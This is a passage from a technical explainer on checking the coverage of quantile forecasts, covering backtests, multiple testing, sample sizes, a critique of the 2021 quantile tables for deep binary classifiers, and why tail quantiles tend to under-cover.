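When only one property fails, the joint test is weaker than the test for that property. Campbell gives the example of a 95% value-at-risk whose overall exceedance rate is correct, but the chance of an exceedance is 20% on the day after an exceedance and 4.2% on other days. With a year of data, the clustering test detects this problem 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. The clustering test also compares each day only with the day before, so it has no power against exceedances that tend to recur a week apart.

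At the 99% level, there are so few exceedances that clustering is hard to detect, so passing the joint test is weak evidence that they are independent. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) simulated the test on 572 days, with 5,000 repetitions per setting. At the 95% level, the test had 84% power when the chance of an exceedance was 20 points higher after another exceedance. At the 99% level, its power was high only when the difference was 50 points or more, meaning that at least half of all exceedances were immediately followed by another.

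### Many cells from the same test cases

A typical coverage table has several quantile levels, and they all share the same test cases. Suppose the test outcomes happen to run low, so that a perfect 80% quantile covers 84% of them. The other 16% should split about evenly between those above and those below the 90% quantile, so the 90% quantile will cover 92% on average. Half of the gap at one level carries over to the next. The correlation between coverage at levels τ₁ < τ₂ is

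√(τ₁(1 − τ₂) / (τ₂(1 − τ₁))),

which is 0.67 for the 80% and 90% levels and 0.82 for the 50% and 60% levels. Four neighbouring rows with gaps in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent failures.

Pearson's Q test avoids the overlap by counting the outcomes between neighbouring quantiles, so each outcome falls into only one bin. For each bin, it divides the squared difference between the observed and expected counts by the expected count, then adds up the results. With k bins, the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Using several levels also helps to detect errors. Campbell simulated a year of trading in which the forecast used 90% of the true volatility. A Q test with boundaries at the 1%, 5% and 10% tails detected the error 35.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% for Kupiec's test at the 1% tail alone. When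 the forecast used 75% of the true volatility, the figures were 94.2% and 79.7%.

Checking more cells produces more false alarms on average. A table with 14 perfect models and nine levels has 126 cells, and on average about six of them would fail a 5% test. Correlation between cells doesn't change that average, but it makes the failures come in groups. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of cells, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. It is overcautious when the cells are strongly correlated. For nine levels, it raises the cut-off from 1.96 standard errors to 2.77. Picking out the worst cell also makes a false alarm more likely, including when the cells are groups of inputs.

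Because of chance, even a perfect model will have a measured probabilistic calibration error (PCE) above zero. With nine levels from 10% to 90%, its expected value is about 0.34/√m for m test cases, or 3.4 points with 100 cases and 1.1 points with 1,000. The flawed delivery network has a true PCE of 2.5 points, so either model could easily score 3 points on 100 cases.

Noise affects finer measures even more. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, grouping forecasts by their predicted value raised the measured error of the forecasting model TimesFM 2.5 by 2.4 points. On the 49 dataset configurations where the error expected from noise alone could be subtracted, the increase was 0.6 points.

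Checking the same forecast every day is another form of multiple testing. A team that runs a 5% test each morning and stops at the first failure will eventually reject almost any accurate forecast. One solution is a running score designed for continuous checking. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies such a method for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, but the idea also works for plain exceedances. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2.98 after each exceedance of the 99% quantile and by 0.98 after every other day. If the exceedance probability is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2.98 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the team keeps checking. This method has less power, however. If the seventh exceedance comes on day 250, the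 score is 15.4, too low to reject the forecast, although Kupiec's test would reject it.

### Dependent cases and overlapping splits

All the standard errors so far assume independent test cases. When misses cluster, coverage varies more from one test set to another, as *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) notes for persistent positive correlation. If the probability of a miss depends only on whether the previous day was a miss, and is higher by ρ when it was, the variance of the coverage grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so 1,000 cases estimate coverage about as precisely as 333 independent ones.

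The loss can be much larger for forecasts with many steps. An electricity model tested on 100 days of hourly forecasts has 2,400 outcomes, which would give a standard error of 0.6 points at the 90% level if they were independent. But if a heatwave pushes demand above the forecast for a whole day, that day's 24 outcomes are almost one observation. If the hours of each day were always covered or missed together, the standard error would be 3 points, the same as for 100 independent cases. Similarly, the Basel Committee noted in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) that a sudden change in the markets could cause a bank several exceedances for a single reason.

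Repeated random splits create a different kind of dependence. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (Boruah, 2026) tested interval methods on five datasets, each split at random 50 times. The smallest dataset has 437 cases, with 88 in each test set. Its 50 test sets contain 4,400 outcomes in total, but each case appears in about ten of them. Treating the 4,400 outcomes as independent would give a standard error of 0.45 percentage points at the 90% level. If the predictions barely changed between splits, the average coverage would approach the coverage on the whole dataset, which has a standard error of 1.4 points as an estimate of coverage in the wider population.

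Boruah points out that her 95% intervals, computed as if the splits were independent, are too narrow for this reason. More splits would narrow them further without adding any data.

### Test cases needed to detect a 2-point gap

A test set just large enough for a 2-point gap to count as significant is too small, because by luck the measured gap will fall below the true one half the time. To detect the gap with 80% probability in a two-sided 5% test, the normal approximation requires

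m = [1.96·√(τ(1 − τ)) + 0.84·√(c(1 − c))]² / (τ − c)²

independent cases, where c is the true coverage. At the 99% level, this gives 287, but exact binomial probabilities require 340. The last column of the table shows the number needed to detect a different error, a fifth more outcomes above the quantile than there should be.

| Nominal level | True coverage 2 points too low | Cases needed | Coverage with a fifth more exceedances | Cases needed |
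|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 4,900 | 40% | 190 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,860 | 88% | 1,860 |
| 99% | 97% | 340 | 98.8% | 20,500 |

A 2-point gap takes the fewest cases to detect at the 99% level only because it triples the exceedances, from 1% to 3% of outcomes. A bank that gets 250 outcomes a year would need 82 years of data to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%.

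## What did the 2021 coverage tables for deep binary classifiers show?

Calculations like these need the number of test cases, and published coverage tables do not always include it. *Estimation and Applications of Quantiles in Deep Binary Classification* (Tambwekar, Maiya and colleagues, 2021) contains an early pair of such tables for neural networks. The networks were trained only on yes/no labels but had to predict quantiles of the continuous quantity behind the labels. The tables give coverage at nine levels for six simulated datasets and for 18 classification tasks built from public data. The paper appeared online in February 2021, and a journal version followed in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2022.

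### Quantiles behind a yes/no label

Suppose the restaurant stops recording delivery times and notes only whether each delivery was late, meaning it took 30.5 minutes or more. The delivery time is now a hidden response. If we measure it in minutes above 30.5, the label is 1 (late) when the hidden response is at least zero.

Work on this problem goes back to the economist Charles Manski, who showed in 1975 how to estimate a median regression from such labels and extended the method to other quantiles in 1985. His criterion jumps whenever a prediction crosses zero, so Horowitz and later Kordas replaced the jump with a smooth curve. *Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection (2021)* applied the smoothed criterion to a network that outlines lesions in medical images. Tambwekar and colleagues instead built on a Bayesian method from 2012,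 which assumes a particular distribution for the noise. Their model is

z = f_τ(x) + ε, with label 1 if z ≥ 0 and label 0 otherwise,

where z is the hidden response, f_τ(x) is the network's output for level τ, and the noise ε follows an asymmetric Laplace distribution. Its density is τ(1 − τ)·exp(−ρ_τ(ε)), where ρ_τ is the pinball loss. The τ-quantile of this noise is zero, so f_τ(x) is the τ-quantile of z.

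For an analyst who can observe z, maximising the likelihood under this assumption is the same as minimising the pinball loss, which leads to the true quantile whatever distribution the real noise has. With labels, the assumption has more influence, because it sets the probability of a late delivery:

P(label = 1) = 1 − τ·exp(−(1 − τ)·f) if f > 0, and (1 − τ)·exp(τ·f) if f ≤ 0.

The loss is −ln P(label = 1) for a late delivery and −ln P(label = 0) for one on time. This is the usual classifier loss, but with a different curve linking the output to the probability. If the 90% quantile for a trip is zero, the formula gives a 10% chance of being late, as it should.

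One network predicts all nine quantiles, using shared first layers followed by a small separate network for each quantile. Tambwekar and colleagues added a penalty for crossings, similar to the one described earlier, and found that a weight of 1 prevented them in most cases. They also proved that the slope of the loss never exceeds the larger of τ and 1 − τ, and that its curvature is bounded. Under existing theory, these bounds mean that a large enough network approaches the function with the lowest expected loss as the training set grows. They described the network as a decompressor, which recovers a signal from labels that keep only one bit of it.

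### The two tables

The simulated datasets have inputs drawn between −1 and 1 and outputs made by adding noise to a curve. The first curve is 5·sin(8x), with standard normal noise. The noise is symmetric in the first five datasets and skewed in the sixth.

For the real data, Tambwekar and colleagues turned each of nine public regression datasets into two classification tasks, using one threshold that gives balanced classes and another that gives unbalanced ones. In Abalone, where the outcome is the number of rings in a shell, the thresholds are 9 and 7. They trained the networks on the class labels and used the original numbers to measure coverage. Both tables use an important rescaling step, which is covered in its own subsection below.

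| Dataset (coverage in %) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, first (sine curve) | 10 | 18 | 28 | 40 | 51 | 59 | 69 | 81 | 92 |
| Simulated, fourth | 4 | 9 | 22 | 37 | 50 | 67 | 75 | 82 | 91 |
| Wine, threshold 5 | 8 | 18 | 27 | 38 | 49 | 61 | 72 | 83 | 92 |
| Abalone, threshold 9 | 8 | 19 | 27 | 35 | 55 | 68 | 79 | 88 | 97 |
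| Redshift, threshold 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 32 | 45 | 70 | 77 | 88 | 96 |
| Yacht, threshold 7.5 | 19 | 34 | 41 | 45 | 51 | 69 | 84 | 91 | 98 |

The authors concluded that coverages were "very close to their nominal values around the median" and less precise further from it. They suggested that at the lower quantiles, the density of the outcomes affected precision more than the factor τ(1 − τ) did.

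Averaging the gaps over all rows supports only part of this reading. The first two rows below ignore the direction of each gap, but the third keeps it, so a positive number there means the predicted quantiles were too high on average.

| Average gap, in points | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, size only | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
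| Real, size only | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Real, with direction | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +4.2 | +5.1 | +3.7 | +1.6 |

On the real data, the gap is smallest at the median and largest at the 60% and 70% levels. The outermost quantiles have smaller gaps than most of those in between. The 60% and 70% quantiles are both too high in 17 of the 18 rows, the exception being Yacht with a threshold of 2. On the simulated data, the largest average gap is at the 30% level.

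The outer quantiles are more often too far from the center than too close to it. The 10% quantile is too low in 11 of the 18 rows, and the 90% quantile is too high in 11. Both happen in eight rows. The 80% interval between these two quantiles covers 81.7% of outcomes on average, but coverage ranges from 72% for Yacht with a threshold of 2 to 89% for Abalone with a threshold of 9. The central 20% interval, from the 40% quantile to the 60% quantile, covers 24.5% on average.

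### What the labels determine

Before asking whether these gaps are large, it helps to ask what a perfect network could have learned. Take all deliveries with the same inputs and suppose that a share p of them are late. The expected loss is lowest when the model's P(label = 1) equals p. Solving the formula above for f gives the best possible output at each level:

f_τ = ln(τ/(1 − p))/(1 − τ) if p > 1 − τ, and ln(p/(1 − τ))/τ otherwise.

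All nine outputs therefore depend only on p. In the running example, 8 km trips take 41 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 11, so 83% of them are late. A trip that takes 31.5 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 1 minute is late about as often. The network would give both trips nearly the same quantiles, although their true 90% quantiles are 55 and 33 minutes.

The distances between the outputs also come from the assumed noise rather than the data. For the 8 km trip, the best possible outputs are −0.8 at the 10% level, 2.2 at the median and 16.7 at the 90% level. The true quantiles, in minutes relative to the threshold, are −3.6, 10.5 and 24.6. The 90% output is nearly eight times the median output, but the true 90% quantile is only 2.3 times the true median, so no change of units can turn the outputs into the true quantiles.

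The mismatch arises because each output assumes a different noise distribution for the same hidden response. The model fixes the noise scale at 1 for every quantile level. This gives the noise a variance of 8 at the median, as Song, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note for the same kind of model in *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Misclassified Binary Data*. At the 10% and 90% levels, the variance works out to 101.

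In general, binary labels don't determine the scale of the hidden response, so it has to be fixed by assumption. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models (2013)* contains a one-line proof. Multiplying the hidden response by any positive number leaves its sign unchanged, so the labels are the same. A flexible network makes the problem worse, because the multiplier can vary with the inputs. Scharf, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hierarchical approaches for flexible and interpretable binary regression models* that infinitely many hidden variables produce the same probability curve, and that the choice among them doesn't affect probability predictions if the model is flexible enough.

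The choice of normalization does matter to anyone who interprets the hidden scale. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares such scales to temperature. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in kelvin. Gao recommends using quantities that do not depend on the normalization, such as the probability of each label.

Labels determine the sign of each quantile. The best possible f_τ is positive exactly when p is greater than 1 − τ, whatever the true noise looks like. The network can therefore learn whether the 90% quantile for a trip is above or below 30.5 minutes, but not by how much.

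### Rescaling by the median

Since the outputs had no units, Tambwekar and colleagues rescaled both sides before counting coverage:

1. Subtract the threshold from the hidden responses, then shift and scale them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the predicted medians.
3. Subtract that mean from every predicted quantile, at all nine levels, and divide by that standard deviation.

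Subtracting the threshold has no effect, because the shift to mean 0 removes any constant. The result therefore does not depend on zero, the one point on the hidden scale that the labels fix.

Centring helps the predicted median reach 50% coverage. With symmetric noise, the hidden responses and their true medians have the same mean, so centring both the responses and the network's medians at 0 removes any constant error in those medians. Some predicted medians will still be too high and others too low, but these errors tend to cancel in the overall count.

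Matching the standard deviations is more of a problem. Delivery times vary more than their medians, which differ from trip to trip, because each delivery also deviates from its own median. Over the three equally common distances, the true medians have a standard deviation of 8.6 minutes and the delivery times have one of 12.2 minutes. Scaling both standard deviations to 1 stretches the predictions by a factor of 1.43 relative to the outcomes.

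The next table applies the rescaling to the true quantiles for these trips and to the best possible outputs of a network trained on late/on-time labels, given by the formula above. The network's outputs never cross, so the crossing penalty would not change them.

| Nominal level | True quantiles, before rescaling | True quantiles, after rescaling | Best network trained on labels, after rescaling |
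|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| 70% | 70% | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 93.8% | 98.5% |

Even perfect quantiles look too wide after the rescaling, with 94% coverage at the 90% level and 4% at the 10% level. The network trained on labels is furthest from nominal coverage at the 70% and 90% levels. Its median has 47% coverage, which is close to nominal, but this is an average of 16% for 2 km trips, 68% for 5 km trips and 58% for 8 km trips.

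Real networks stop short of the best possible outputs, so the published gaps need not follow this table. The simulated results do fit the stretching argument in one respect. The first dataset has little noise relative to its curve, so the rescaling would stretch perfect predictions by only about 4%, and its average gap over the nine levels is 1.1 points. In the fourth dataset, whose curve oscillates increasingly fast near zero, the noise varies more than the curve, so the stretch factor would be at least 1.6. This dataset has the largest average gap of the six, 4.8 points, and its lower quantiles are clearly too low, with 4% coverage at the 10% level and 9% at the 20% level.

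The sixth simulated dataset has skewed noise (chi-squared with two degrees of freedom), whose mean is well above its median. Centring the true medians on the mean of the hidden responses therefore moves them up. About 63% of such noise lies below its own mean, so the shifted medians would cover about 63% of outcomes. The published coverage is 49%, only 1 point from the nominal 50%, but a network that had recovered the true median up to shift and scale would have missed by about 13 points.

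### Test-set size, repeats and error bars

The study does not report the number of simulated points, the split between training and test cases, the number of repeated runs or any error bars for its coverage tables. Without m, we cannot apply the standard-error formula, which matters most for the smallest datasets.

The Yacht dataset has 308 cases, each a towing-tank measurement of a hull's resistance. With a threshold of 7.5, the 10% quantile covers 19% of outcomes. This 9-point gap could be a clear failure or chance, depending on how many cases were counted. If all 308 were counted, the standard error is 1.7 points and the gap is more than five standard errors. On a 20% test set of 62 cases, the standard error is 3.8 points and the gap is 2.4 standard errors. On a 10% test set, the gap is 1.7 standard errors, which is unremarkable in a table with 162 cells.

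The medians give some indirect evidence that the published coverage was computed on whole datasets or averaged over many runs. Four of the datasets have about 1,000 cases or fewer: Yacht, Boston (506), Energy (768) and Concrete (1,030). In their eight rows, the median's coverage is on average only 0.75 points from 50%. A perfect median tested once on 20% of each dataset would miss 50% by about 3.8 points on average by chance. Centring on the test outcomes removes roughly 40% of that gap if errors are normally distributed, which still leaves 2.3 points. Counting every case in each dataset would give about 1.0 point, much closer to the published figure.

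In another experiment, which tested robustness to wrong labels, they trained networks on partly flipped labels and scored accuracy on "the entire real dataset", which would include the training cases. If the coverage tables also include training cases, they are hard to interpret, because a network that has partly memorised its labels gives higher outputs to the training cases with high hidden responses, and it cannot do this for new cases.

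Chance can't explain the gaps on the large datasets. With a threshold of $200,000, the predicted median for California house prices covers 57% of outcomes instead of 50%. Even if the test set were only 20% of the dataset's 20,640 cases, the standard error would be 0.8 points and the gap about nine standard errors. The 18 rows also provide less evidence than 18 independent results would, because both tasks from one dataset use the same hidden responses after rescaling, when the threshold drops out.

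### A check that needs only labels

The same study contains a test that avoids the hidden scale, because it uses only the signs of the quantiles, which the labels do determine. Tambwekar and colleagues give each case a confidence score δ, the smallest distance at which zero lies between the quantiles at levels 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. For example, if the predicted median for a trip is positive, the network predicts "late". If the 20% quantile is exactly zero, δ is 0.3, and 20% of such trips should arrive on time despite the prediction. In general, the share of wrong predictions should be 0.5 − δ.

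The paper compared this prediction with the observed error rates in all 18 tasks. For Redshift with a threshold of 0.65, the expected error rates at scores of 0.1 to 0.5 were 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the observed rates were 40%, 32%, 20%, 12% and 2%. R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.54 and 0.99 on every dataset except Yacht.

On Yacht, R² was −9.6 with one threshold and −1.6 with the other. With a threshold of 2, the classifier should have been wrong on 40% of cases with a score of 0.1, but it was wrong on 13%. However, only 3% of cases had scores below 0.4, which is at most about nine of the dataset's 308 yachts. Classification was easy on this dataset (98% accuracy), so there were very few uncertain cases for testing the uncertainty estimates.

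Two of the four authors continued in this direction. In *QuantProb*, Challa, Saha and Dhavala (2023) train a second network to predict, for each of many levels, whether a trained classifier's score exceeds a cut-off for that level. The predicted probability of a class is the share of levels at which the answer is yes. They prove that this share equals the true class probability if the original model is correct. They presented the method at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2024.

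Challa and colleagues measured the error of the predicted probabilities as the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which requires only labels. The test images were small photographs in ten classes, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the error of the standard probabilities rose, while that of the quantile-based ones stayed roughly constant, though above zero. Challa and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining error with Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that fits a simple curve to held-out cases. This brought the error to zero on clean images, but the error then rose with the severity of the corruption, as it had for the standard probabilities.

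## Why is coverage often accurate near the median and worse in the tails?

Rescaling alone shifts the outer rows of the 2021 classifier tables, so those tables are weak evidence about tails in general. But the pattern Tambwekar and colleagues described, with good coverage near the median and worse coverage away from it, also appears in much simpler settings, where we can calculate the cause.

How strong the pattern looks depends on whether the shortfall is measured in percentage points or relative to the nominal miss rate. A 1-point shortfall in coverage means 2% more misses than the nominal rate at the median, 10% more at the 90% level and twice as many at the 99% level. Someone comparing models by their average gap will use points, but someone sizing a flood barrier or a bank's reserves needs to know the relative increase in misses.

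### The low-density explanation

The suggestion of Tambwekar and colleagues that low density limits precision comes from the classical formula for the variance of a quantile estimated from n independent outcomes, which is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n·f²),

where f is the density at the true quantile, meaning the share of outcomes per minute in that region. Where outcomes are sparse, neighbouring recorded times lie far apart, so a slightly different sample moves the estimate a long way. For standard normal outcomes, f is 0.399 at the median and 0.175 at the 90% quantile. The variance is therefore 1.57/n at the median and 2.92/n at the 90% level, even though τ(1 − τ) is much smaller at 90%.

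So the estimated quantile is less precise in the tail when we measure the error in minutes. A coverage table measures it in shares of outcomes. If the estimate is wrong by a small amount e, its coverage is wrong by about f·e, because f is the share of outcomes in each minute. Multiplying an error by f multiplies its variance by f², which cancels the f² in the formula. The variance of the coverage is

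τ(1 − τ) / n,

which is largest at the median. The next table applies this to 100 recorded trips of 8 km, with a standard deviation of 11 minutes.

| Level | Share of outcomes per minute | Standard error of the quantile | Standard error of its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6% | 1.4 min | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 1.6% | 1.9 min | 3.0 points |
| 99% | 0.24% | 4.1 min | 1.0 point |

The last column has the same formula as the counting error of a test set, except that n is the number of training cases. The two errors add up.

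For a plain sample quantile, the cancellation holds even when the error is large. By the ranking argument used earlier for the eleventh delivery, the coverage of the k-th smallest of n recorded times follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution for every continuous outcome, however heavy its tails.

Sampling noise produces larger coverage gaps, in percentage points, at the median than in the tails, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. It is also nearly as likely to push coverage up as down, so it would mostly average out over many datasets. A shortfall that recurs across datasets needs another explanation.

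### Errors that do not cancel

A network's errors vary from input to input. Suppose delivery times vary around their true median with a standard deviation of 10 minutes on every trip, and the network's 90% quantile is 5 minutes too high for half of the trips and 5 minutes too low for the other half. Its average error is then zero.

The predicted quantile covers 96.3% of deliveries where it is too high, a gain of 6.3 points, and 78.3% where it is too low, a loss of 11.7 points. Overall coverage is 87.3%. The loss is larger because deliveries become rarer further into the tail, so more of them fall in the 5 minutes below the true quantile than in the 5 minutes above it. At the median of a symmetric distribution, equal numbers fall within 5 minutes on either side, so the same errors give coverage of 69.1% and 30.9%, which average exactly 50%.

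Now suppose instead that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The prediction covers an outcome when the noise minus the error is at most 10·z_τ minutes. The errors add variation that the predicted spread leaves out, so this difference has a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 minutes, and coverage is Φ(10·z_τ/11.2).

| Nominal level | Coverage | Gap | Misses, relative to the number promised |
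|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 points | 1.00 times |
| 70% | 68.0% | 2.0 points | 1.07 times |
| 80% | 77.4% | 2.6 points | 1.13 times |
| 90% | 87.4% | 2.6 points | 1.26 times |
| 95% | 92.9% | 2.1 points | 1.41 times |
| 99% | 98.1% | 0.9 points | 1.87 times |

The gap in percentage points is largest at about the 85% level, then shrinks because nearly all outcomes are covered at the highest levels. But the ratio of actual to nominal misses keeps rising, and reaches nearly two at the 99% level. The errors are symmetric in the lower quantiles, so the 10% quantile covers 12.6% of outcomes.

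For small errors with standard deviation s and mean zero, the general approximation is

coverage ≈ τ + ½·f′·s²,

where f′ is the slope of the density at the true quantile. If the density is falling there, coverage drops. For normal noise, the slope is zero at the median and steepest one standard deviation above it, at the 84% level.

Coverage at the median is therefore accurate only if the density is flat there, which is not true of skewed outcomes. Suppose each trip takes a fixed minimum time plus an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of 10 minutes. If the predictions are again 5 minutes too high for half of the trips and 5 minutes too low for the rest, 43.6% of trips fall below the predicted median and 88.7% fall below the predicted 90% quantile. The gap between actual and nominal coverage is then about five times as large at the median as at the 90% level.

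These examples all assume that the errors average zero. In practice, training also sets the model's intercept, the constant added to every prediction, and the intercept can partly offset the other errors or increase them.

### The theorem of Bai and colleagues

Bai and colleagues worked out the combined effect for linear quantile regression. They assume that each outcome is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise. The inputs are independent and normal, and the noise has the same smooth distribution for every case. The model is linear too, so it could represent the true quantile exactly, and it minimises the pinball loss on n training cases without any penalty. They then let n and d grow together, with d/n fixed at a small value. For a level α above one half, coverage converges to a value below α, which for small d/n is approximately

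α − (α − ½)·d/n.

With ten training cases per input, d/n is 0.1 and the 90% quantile covers about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 86%. By symmetry, the 10% quantile covers about 14%, so the 80% interval contains only about 72% of outcomes. The formula does not involve the noise distribution or its density.

The formula also applies approximately to the plain sample quantile. With n recorded times and nτ a whole number, every value between the nτ-th and (nτ + 1)-th smallest times minimises the pinball loss. The lower of these two times covers nτ/(n + 1) of new outcomes on average, and the upper covers (nτ + 1)/(n + 1). The midpoint of these two coverages is τ − (τ − ½)/(n + 1), which is almost the theorem's formula with a single parameter.

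In classical theory, d stays fixed while n grows, and coverage converges to the nominal level. This is consistent with the theorem, because d/n goes to zero. The bias also shrinks faster than the noise. With 10 inputs and 1,000 training cases, the bias at the 90% level is 0.4 points, which is hard to detect when the standard error is about 0.95 points. With 100 inputs, the bias is 4 points and the standard error is about the same.

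### How the proof works

Since the inputs are normal, the errors of a linear fit are normal across cases as well. Coverage then depends on only two numbers, the distance between the learned weights ŵ and the true weights w, and the learned intercept b̂:

coverage = E[F(‖ŵ − w‖·G + b̂)],

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise and G is a standard normal variable. Bai and colleagues prove that both numbers settle at fixed values as n and d grow, and that a system of three equations determines these values.

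When d/n is small, the squared distance is approximately

(d/n)·α(1 − α)/f².

This is d times the variance of a sample quantile, with each of the d weights contributing one share. Low density does matter here. For normal noise and d/n = 0.1, the standard deviation of the error across cases is 0.40 noise standard deviations at the median, 0.54 at the 90% level and 0.67 at the 95% level. Because errors in minutes are larger for tail quantiles, the coverage gap in percentage points keeps growing with the level. In the previous table, where errors were the same size at every level, the gap peaked at 85%.

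The intercept supplies the rest. The table splits the change in coverage into two parts, for d/n = 0.1, by applying the small-d/n formulas in the proof to two kinds of noise. (The theorem requires a smooth density, so the exponential case needs its sharp corner rounded off.)

| Noise and level | Errors in the weights | Error in the intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
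| Normal, 90% | −3.3 points | −0.7 points | −4.0 points |
| Exponential, 50% | −2.5 points | +2.5 points | 0 |
| Exponential, 90% | −4.5 points | +0.5 points | −4.0 points |

The learned intercept is slightly too low for normal noise, which adds to the coverage shortfall. It is too high for exponential noise, and at the median this exactly offsets the effect of the skewed density. The total shortfall is the same for both types of noise. Bai and colleagues prove that the intercept error can be positive or negative depending on the noise, and conclude that errors in the weights are the main source of under-coverage.

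With normal noise, the estimated median is typically off by 0.4 noise standard deviations for an individual case. The table still shows zeros at the median because the errors on the two sides cancel.

A further theorem relaxes some of the assumptions. The inputs need only be symmetric around zero, and the noise can be larger for some inputs than for others, as long as it is symmetric with a single peak. The true quantile must still be linear, the level must be above 75%, and the intercept is taken as known. Any estimate of the weights with a small enough error then under-covers by at least a constant times the squared error. The argument does not depend on how the weights were estimated, so it is not specific to the pinball loss.

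### Simulations and a check on real inputs

Bai and colleagues simulated the linear model with 100 inputs, between 2 and 50 training cases per input, and levels from 50% to 98%, drawing eight datasets for each combination. The simulated coverage agreed very closely with the exact value from the three equations. The short formula was accurate for almost all values of d/n at the 80% level, but only for small values at 90% and 95%. It is not reliable at the 99% level unless there are many cases per input.

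Coverage also fell short on real inputs, but by less than the short formula predicts. Bai and colleagues cut the training set of the medical-expenditure dataset, which has 139 inputs, until there were five cases per input. A linear model's 90% quantile then covered 87.2% of outcomes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over eight seeds, whereas the formula gives 82%. Coverage was 87.0% with the artificial linear outcomes, so the model's shape does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that survey answers overlap a good deal, so the 139 inputs may behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

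In 2025, Gibbs and colleagues drew 300 training cases from a linear model with normal inputs and normal noise, fitted the 90% quantile, and counted misses on 2,000 new cases. They repeated this 100 times for each number of inputs. With one input, the miss rate was on target at 10%. It was visibly above the target with 15 or 30 inputs, although analysts would not normally call a problem with 15 inputs and 300 cases high-dimensional. With 90 inputs, it was more than twice the target. The short formula gives miss rates of 12%, 14% and 22% for 15, 30 and 90 inputs.

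They also tested nominal 90% intervals on two public datasets, using 400 training cases to predict crime rates and 200 to predict how often readers shared news articles. They used random subsets of the inputs, up to 99 for crime and 55 for news. On both datasets, the miss rate of ordinary quantile regression rose well above 10% as they added inputs.

### When the model fits the training data exactly

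Setting d = n in the short formula gives a coverage of α − (α − ½) = 50% at every level. The formula is not valid there, but Bai and colleagues proved that coverage is also roughly 50% for linear models that reproduce every training outcome.

A model that fits the training data exactly has zero pinball loss at every quantile level, so it can't learn the spread from that data. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights. An upper quantile needs a positive shift above the middle of the distribution, which the intercept would normally provide. In this fit, the intercept is close to zero, with a typical size proportional to 1/√d. For symmetric noise, the remaining errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, so coverage is close to 50%.

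The shortfall is then almost zero for the median and about 40 points for the 90% quantile. Adding data does not help if the number of inputs grows in proportion.

These theorems do not cover deep networks. The number of weights in a network is not the d in the formula, and a network whose training stops early may have more parameters than training cases without fitting the data exactly. But the basic mechanism needs only prediction errors that vary between cases and a density that falls towards the tail, so it does not depend on the model being linear.

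### Few cases in the tail

About n(1 − τ) training cases lie beyond a quantile, and a network with more inputs has fewer of these cases per input. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) gives a rule of thumb, which *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) credits to Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val. Under this rule, the usual normal approximation for the estimated coefficients is doubtful when there are fewer than about 30 tail cases per input, although 15 to 20 can be enough when the inputs are continuous.

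The rule concerns confidence intervals for the coefficients, but the same ratio appears in the coverage formula. If k = (1 − α)·n/d is the number of tail cases per input, the formula implies that misses exceed the promised number by a fraction (α − ½)/k. For a restaurant with 1,000 recorded deliveries and 10 inputs, this gives:

| Level | Tail cases per input | Expected coverage | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
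| 50% | 50 | 50.0% | none |
| 90% | 10 | 89.6% | 4% |
| 99% | 1 | 98.5% | 49% |

The gaps of 0.4 and 0.5 points look alike, but the 99% quantile has half as many misses again as it should.

Tail cases are even scarcer within rare groups. The 2009 paper gives the example of an input that marks 2% of the sample, for which only 2% of the tail cases are relevant. If 20 of the 1,000 deliveries go by ferry, on average about two of them lie beyond their 90% quantile and 0.2 beyond their 99% quantile.

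Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, call a quantile level extreme when the expected number of cases beyond it stays bounded, and may approach zero, as the sample grows. With 1,000 simulated outcomes and no inputs, they found that the estimated quantiles were clearly too low above the 99.9% level. Minimising the pinball loss cannot produce a value above the largest outcome in the sample. On average, 99.9% of new outcomes fall below that value, so new outcomes exceed a "99.99% quantile" estimated from 1,000 cases about ten times as often as they should.

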